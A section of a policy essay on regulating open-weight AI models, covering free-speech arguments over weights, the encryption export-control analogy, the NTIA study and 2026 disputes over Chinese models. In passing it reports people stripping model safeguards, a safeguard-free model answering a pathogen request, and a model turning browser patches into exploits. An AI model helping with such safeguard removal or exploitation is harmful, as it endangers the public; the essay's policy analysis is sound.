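In comments to the NTIA, CDT (2024) described *Junger* as a ruling against the government. That overstates the result, because the judges said the record did not settle whether national security justified the controls. The government had relaxed the rules before any appeals court issued a lasting decision against them.

### Whether weights are speech

Weights are harder to defend as speech than the source code in these cases, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who argues that a padlock is not speech, even though handing one to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

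Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game merely because its code is unreadable, since people have a right to play it, and they might have a similar right to use AI models. He thinks this right would rarely require access to the weights, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. This argument is weaker for people who need the weights themselves, such as researchers who study a model's internal workings.

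In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they think it probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write, teach and discuss. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so the paper comes from people looking for restrictions that would survive in court.

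Their argument relies on comparing weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the judges expressed "no opinion" on it because Snuffle did not involve any. CDT points to a later case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court held that object code can be expressive too. That court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, so courts may allow restrictions on a file even if they recognize it as speech.

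CDT also argues, more ambitiously, that weights are "arguably more expressive" than encryption code, because they mathematically reflect a vast amount of human writing and images, and anyone who runs them can produce an enormous range of new expression. American law also protects people's right to receive information. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), also sent to the NTIA, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over open models. CDT's argument has a weakness, since it mostly concerns what a model produces. A printing press makes a vast range of expression possible too, but it is still a machine. However, a government that licensed printing presses would quickly run into the First Amendment, so the comparison does not settle the question in the government's favor. No American court is known to have decided whether weights are speech.

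Given that uncertainty, Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to plan as if courts will protect AI models. A licence requirement for open release would then count as an "administrative prior restraint", which can be lawful if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides access to the courts and makes the government justify each refusal. The rules in *Bernstein* lacked most of these protections, but Congress could write them into the licensing system that Gladstone AI proposed.

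An outright ban would be riskier. If courts treated it as a classic prior restraint, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher discuss a rare case from 1979 in which the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Evidence that a particular model gives substantial help with biological weapons might persuade a court, but a general forecast about future models probably would not.

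The same reasoning is a bigger problem for another Gladstone AI idea, blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient. Such research consists of papers and source code, which are much closer than a file of weights to what Bernstein wanted to publish.

EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, applied the encryption cases to the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns and that export controls are especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. The complaint about standards fits *Bernstein* well, but the rest of the comparison is less close because Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, while the directive cut off customers from a commercial service.

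### How well the comparison holds

Critics of weight controls have a strong case that weights are easy to copy. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that open-weight models pose the same problem for export controls as encryption software did.

Their argument about foreign supply is also strong. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so American controls mainly affected who made the sale. Bankston argues that restrictions on American weights would leave China free to use models from France, the United Arab Emirates or its own companies, while slowing innovation in the United States. But foreign encryption was an adequate substitute as long as nobody could break it. A foreign model that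 is a year behind may lack the ability that worries the government, so controlling the strongest American weights could still delay access to that ability.

The damage that export-grade encryption did to American users has no exact counterpart in AI. But a ban on publishing weights could deprive defenders of strong models they can run and modify on their own machines, while attackers used foreign models or stolen copies. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind the closed models that defenders could still rent.

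Supporters of controls can reply that encryption is mainly defensive. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it cannot break into a hospital's computers or help design a pathogen. A capable model can be used for attack as well as defence, so the harm from one release could be more direct and much larger. The potential benefits are larger too, but a government may reasonably give up more to prevent a catastrophe than to preserve its ability to intercept messages. This reply depends on evidence about specific models.

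The export controls also had more effect than critics suggest. They kept strong encryption out of most mainstream products abroad for years, although anyone determined to have it could get it. A similar delay for model weights might be worthwhile if the main danger came from careless or unskilled people, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service.

The comparison is weakest on production. One student could write Snuffle, and any personal computer could run it. Frontier training depends on specialised chips, so the 2018 claim that AI runs on general-purpose hardware no longer describes it. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that on current trends a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The government can therefore identify the few companies that can produce such weights before they publish anything, which it could never do with cryptographers.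 *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives this as a reason to regulate the hardware instead of the weights.

That advantage shrinks over time for any given level of ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026.

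## The opposition from open-source advocates and the replies

Few open-source advocates are on record responding directly to Gladstone AI's proposal. Most of the arguments against restricting weights come from a public consultation that was under way when the proposal was published, and from a 2026 dispute over Chinese models.

### Reactions to the plan in 2024

Gregory Allen, who ran an AI policy centre at CSIS, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the plan's proposed limit on training compute. He noted that American policy used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, never to make training illegal. He accepted that publishing weights makes the risks harder for officials to manage, but asked whether banning it would simply send the open-source community to Europe.

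Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, collected other reactions for TheStreet. Two nonprofits, Control AI and Fairly Trained, welcomed the plan. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, liked its proposals on the AI supply chain but doubted that any law could control the technology. Many others dismissed the plan for lack of evidence. Gladstone's sources had put the chance of AI causing "global and irreversible effects" at between 4% and 20%, and one of the Harris brothers later said that the team had asked only five to ten people. This criticism weakens the plan's warnings about uncontrollable AI more than its case against publishing weights, which depends mainly on people removing a model's safeguards, as they already could in 2024.

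The State Department did not answer TIME's questions in March. In June it told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use, and that people in AI disagreed about how urgent the risks were.

Meanwhile, the NTIA was asking the public whether the government should do anything about open weights (NTIA, 2024). Comments were due on March 27, the same month the plan became public. Advocates made their arguments in those comments, mostly in general terms.

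### Research and security

A researcher who has a model's weights can record the numbers passing through each layer, change some of them and see how the answer changes, while someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, argued in a comment quoted in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* that open weights let far more people work on safety than the few at industry labs. CDT gave the example of researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

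Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, applies the argument to cybersecurity, saying that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The signatories also point to open-source software, where many people examine the same code and fix its flaws.

The comparison with open-source software is weak when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer can find a bug by reading open-source code, correct it and publish an update. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its billions of weights, and a criminal who has downloaded the model will not replace it with a safer version.

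Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. Its main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software companies, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days. If the balance differs this much between fields, a rule based on a model's specific abilities makes more sense than one based on its total training compute.

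A ban on public release could also allow some research if the government let approved scientists work with the weights, an arrangement known as structured access. That would preserve some of the benefit, but whoever chose the scientists might exclude people outside the usual institutions, who EleutherAI argued do useful work.

### Concentration of power

Brooks (2025), in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". He previously led public policy at Stability AI, which told the NTIA that open models spread the economic benefits of AI beyond "Big Tech firms with deep pockets". *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that some calls for tighter regulation came from the major companies leading AI development.

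The 2026 letter adds that companies running their own copy of a model cannot get locked in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic is a good example, since a customer with downloaded weights would have kept access. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the shutdown revealed a government "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers. The Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM 5.2 the day after the directive.

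Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, reply that open weights do not fully solve the concentration of power over AI. Publishing weights gives people a finished model but not the means to build the next one, so everyone else depends on the few frontier developers to keep publishing. R Street itself reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

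Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the letter, sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

### The reach of US law

Thierer, also of R Street, told the NTIA that open models are "truly global in nature". The agency agreed that restrictions could push investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not adopt similar rules.

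This objection is much stronger now than in 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Beijing's Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the frontier. Even a perfectly enforced ban on American publication would have left the strongest downloadable model online.

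MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers that American law reaches further than critics assume. People usually download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all these companies must obey US law. MacCarthy opposes a general ban but would outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that this would drive dangerous models underground, as bans on other harmful material do, even if some people still got hold of them.

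The size of the largest models somewhat supports his argument. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such a machine, but they can rent one outside the United States. Smaller models are also easier to run. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs only 35 gigabytes, which a good workstation can handle.

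MacCarthy accepts that foreign data centers are the real problem and proposes cooperation with China. China may have its own reasons to cooperate. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA study

Advocates' main objection is about marginal risk, the harm an open release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. A frightening demonstration like this does not measure marginal risk. Yoon would also need to know whether the instructions were correct, whether a textbook or a closed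 model would have provided them, and whether a person with bad intentions could carry them out.

In 2024 hardly anyone had measured the danger of publishing model weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that no study had measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. Open-source advocates could fairly say that the danger was unproven, but nobody had shown that it was small.

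The Commerce Department's NTIA gave the official answer in July 2024, five months after Gladstone delivered its plan, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency chose to monitor the risks rather than restrict weights or accept and promote openness. In the *Recommendations* chapter, it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make evidence harder to collect, because fewer people could study the models.

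The agency also doubted that size limits would cover the right models. People were already making sexual images of children with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, but it was too small to meet the government's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model, which began at tens of billions of parameters.

For each serious risk, the NTIA wanted officials to choose an early warning sign, a threshold and a planned response. They would test closed models first, because open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway". For example, if a closed model gave real help with a pathogen in January and open models were six months behind, the government would have until July to decide whether to restrict the open models. Possible responses included licensing, allowing only hosted access,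 and ordering platforms to remove a model.

The NTIA and Gladstone agreed that restrictions work best before anyone publishes a model with a dangerous ability, but they disagreed about what to do while evidence is limited. Gladstone wanted early controls that officials could relax later, whereas the NTIA would allow publication until the evidence justified a restriction. The NTIA's approach depends on the government spotting a threat and acting in time, and the agency admitted that the government could not yet do this for many of the risks.

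### From American weights to Chinese models

The Trump administration favoured openness more strongly than the NTIA. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, said American open models had "geostrategic value" because companies and universities around the world might build on them. Under the plan, developers would decide whether to publish, and the government would create a "supportive environment for open models".

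A year later some officials had second thoughts, but their concern was Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government testing bodies, found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models. TechInformed reported that in 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the testers had to switch off the safeguards on the American closed models.

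According to MacCarthy, administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, meaning training a model on the answers of American ones. Anthropic referred to reports that officials were considering banning US companies from using such models. Unlike Gladstone's proposal, the ban would have punished American users of foreign weights instead of American publishers.

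The open letter followed on July 24. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mozilla, admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released, but they opposed prohibition. By September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) was reporting that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. It said that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. It wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that judgments about which ones were too risky would be based on evidence.

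This position is closer to Gladstone's than it first appears. A mandatory test means little unless a model can fail it, and if an open-weight model failed, its developer presumably could not publish it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in AI safety circles, notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's tests could then block leading open releases, although because of what the models had been shown to do rather than how much compute they used.

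A common objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and nobody takes that as a reason to omit safeguards. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model does without them.

Congress has concentrated on competition with China. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy. These models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good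 as the best closed models. The chairs compared them with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies using Chinese open-weight models, and that the chairs expected removing the models later to take years and cost billions. The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but their first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative", which would mean more American open weights. They worried that Americans were publishing too few good models, whereas Gladstone had worried about what others would do with the weights Americans published.

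### Evidence of harm since 2024

Gladstone predicted that the dangers of open release would outgrow the benefits as models improved. Open models have improved. Raschka measured how far each open-weight model trailed closed models by finding the first public closed model to match its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3, it was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

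Other measures give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measures the gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These figures exclude the stronger models that companies have not released.

Either side can cite a short gap between closed and open models. If a closed model could already do the same thing three months earlier, the open release adds little to what AI can do. But a closed model's owner can still block criminals from using it, so the open release may add a good deal to what criminals can do. A short gap also leaves the government only a few months to prepare.

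Moonshot tried to reduce the risk without withholding the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a new version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The filtering removed about a sixth of the 57-point improvement. Most of the model's hacking ability seems to have come with its general skill at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

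These scores are also unusually useful for judging marginal risk because they include a rival, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The unfiltered Kimi scored almost five points higher than the DeepSeek model, and the released version scored almost five points lower. By this measure, publishing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they could not already download. The test does not measure how many real attacks the model makes possible, or how cheaply someone could restore the missing skills by fine-tuning.

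There is better evidence that open models can do practical damage. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study the code to find the original flaw and exploit it before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at modest cost. Doing this by hand takes skill, so the model could enable more people to try it. The study showed that the method works but did not measure criminal use of it.

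On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

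This is the clearest sign so far that open weights contribute to real harm, and it fits Gladstone's general warning, but it falls well short of the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent. The agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so nobody can tell how many would have happened without open weights. Even without new capabilities, the marginal risk may still be above zero, because criminals can attack more people if AI makes an old kind of attack faster and cheaper.

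Astral Codex Ten argues that governments can wait for harm of this kind to appear before acting. Hacking causes damage that people notice, so politicians would ban open weights long before the damage became unbearable. The essay says much the same applies to biological attacks, since AI will make terrorists slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and the first small attack would bring a crackdown. It says the best counterargument is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first one might not be small.
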